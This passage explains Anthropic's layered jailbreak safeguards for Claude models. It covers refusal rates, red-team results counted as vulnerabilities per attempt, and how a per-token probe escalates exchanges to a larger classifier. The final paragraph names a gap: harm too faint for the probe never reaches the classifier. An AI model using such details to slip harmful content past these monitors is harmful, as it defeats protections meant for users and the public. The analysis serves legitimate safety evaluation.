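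Even with the extra context, all three newer systems refused less traffic than the older one. The cost savings come partly from sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier and partly from newer models and more efficient software.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, which is stronger evidence. But the systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the attackers' questions and rewards during the testing.

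The probe in the final system scores every token, and a high score at any point can send the exchange to the second classifier. This resembles taking the maximum over very small chunks, except that a token's activations reflect the text before it, so a high score at one token can combine evidence from several distant passages. Cunningham and colleagues allowed for this by training the probe with a method that gives little weight to tokens it scores as harmless. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score and respond only when later text changes the opening's meaning.

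The same context also lets earlier filler influence the score, which scoring chunks separately would prevent. The exchange classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so harm too faint for the probe to detect never reaches the classifier.
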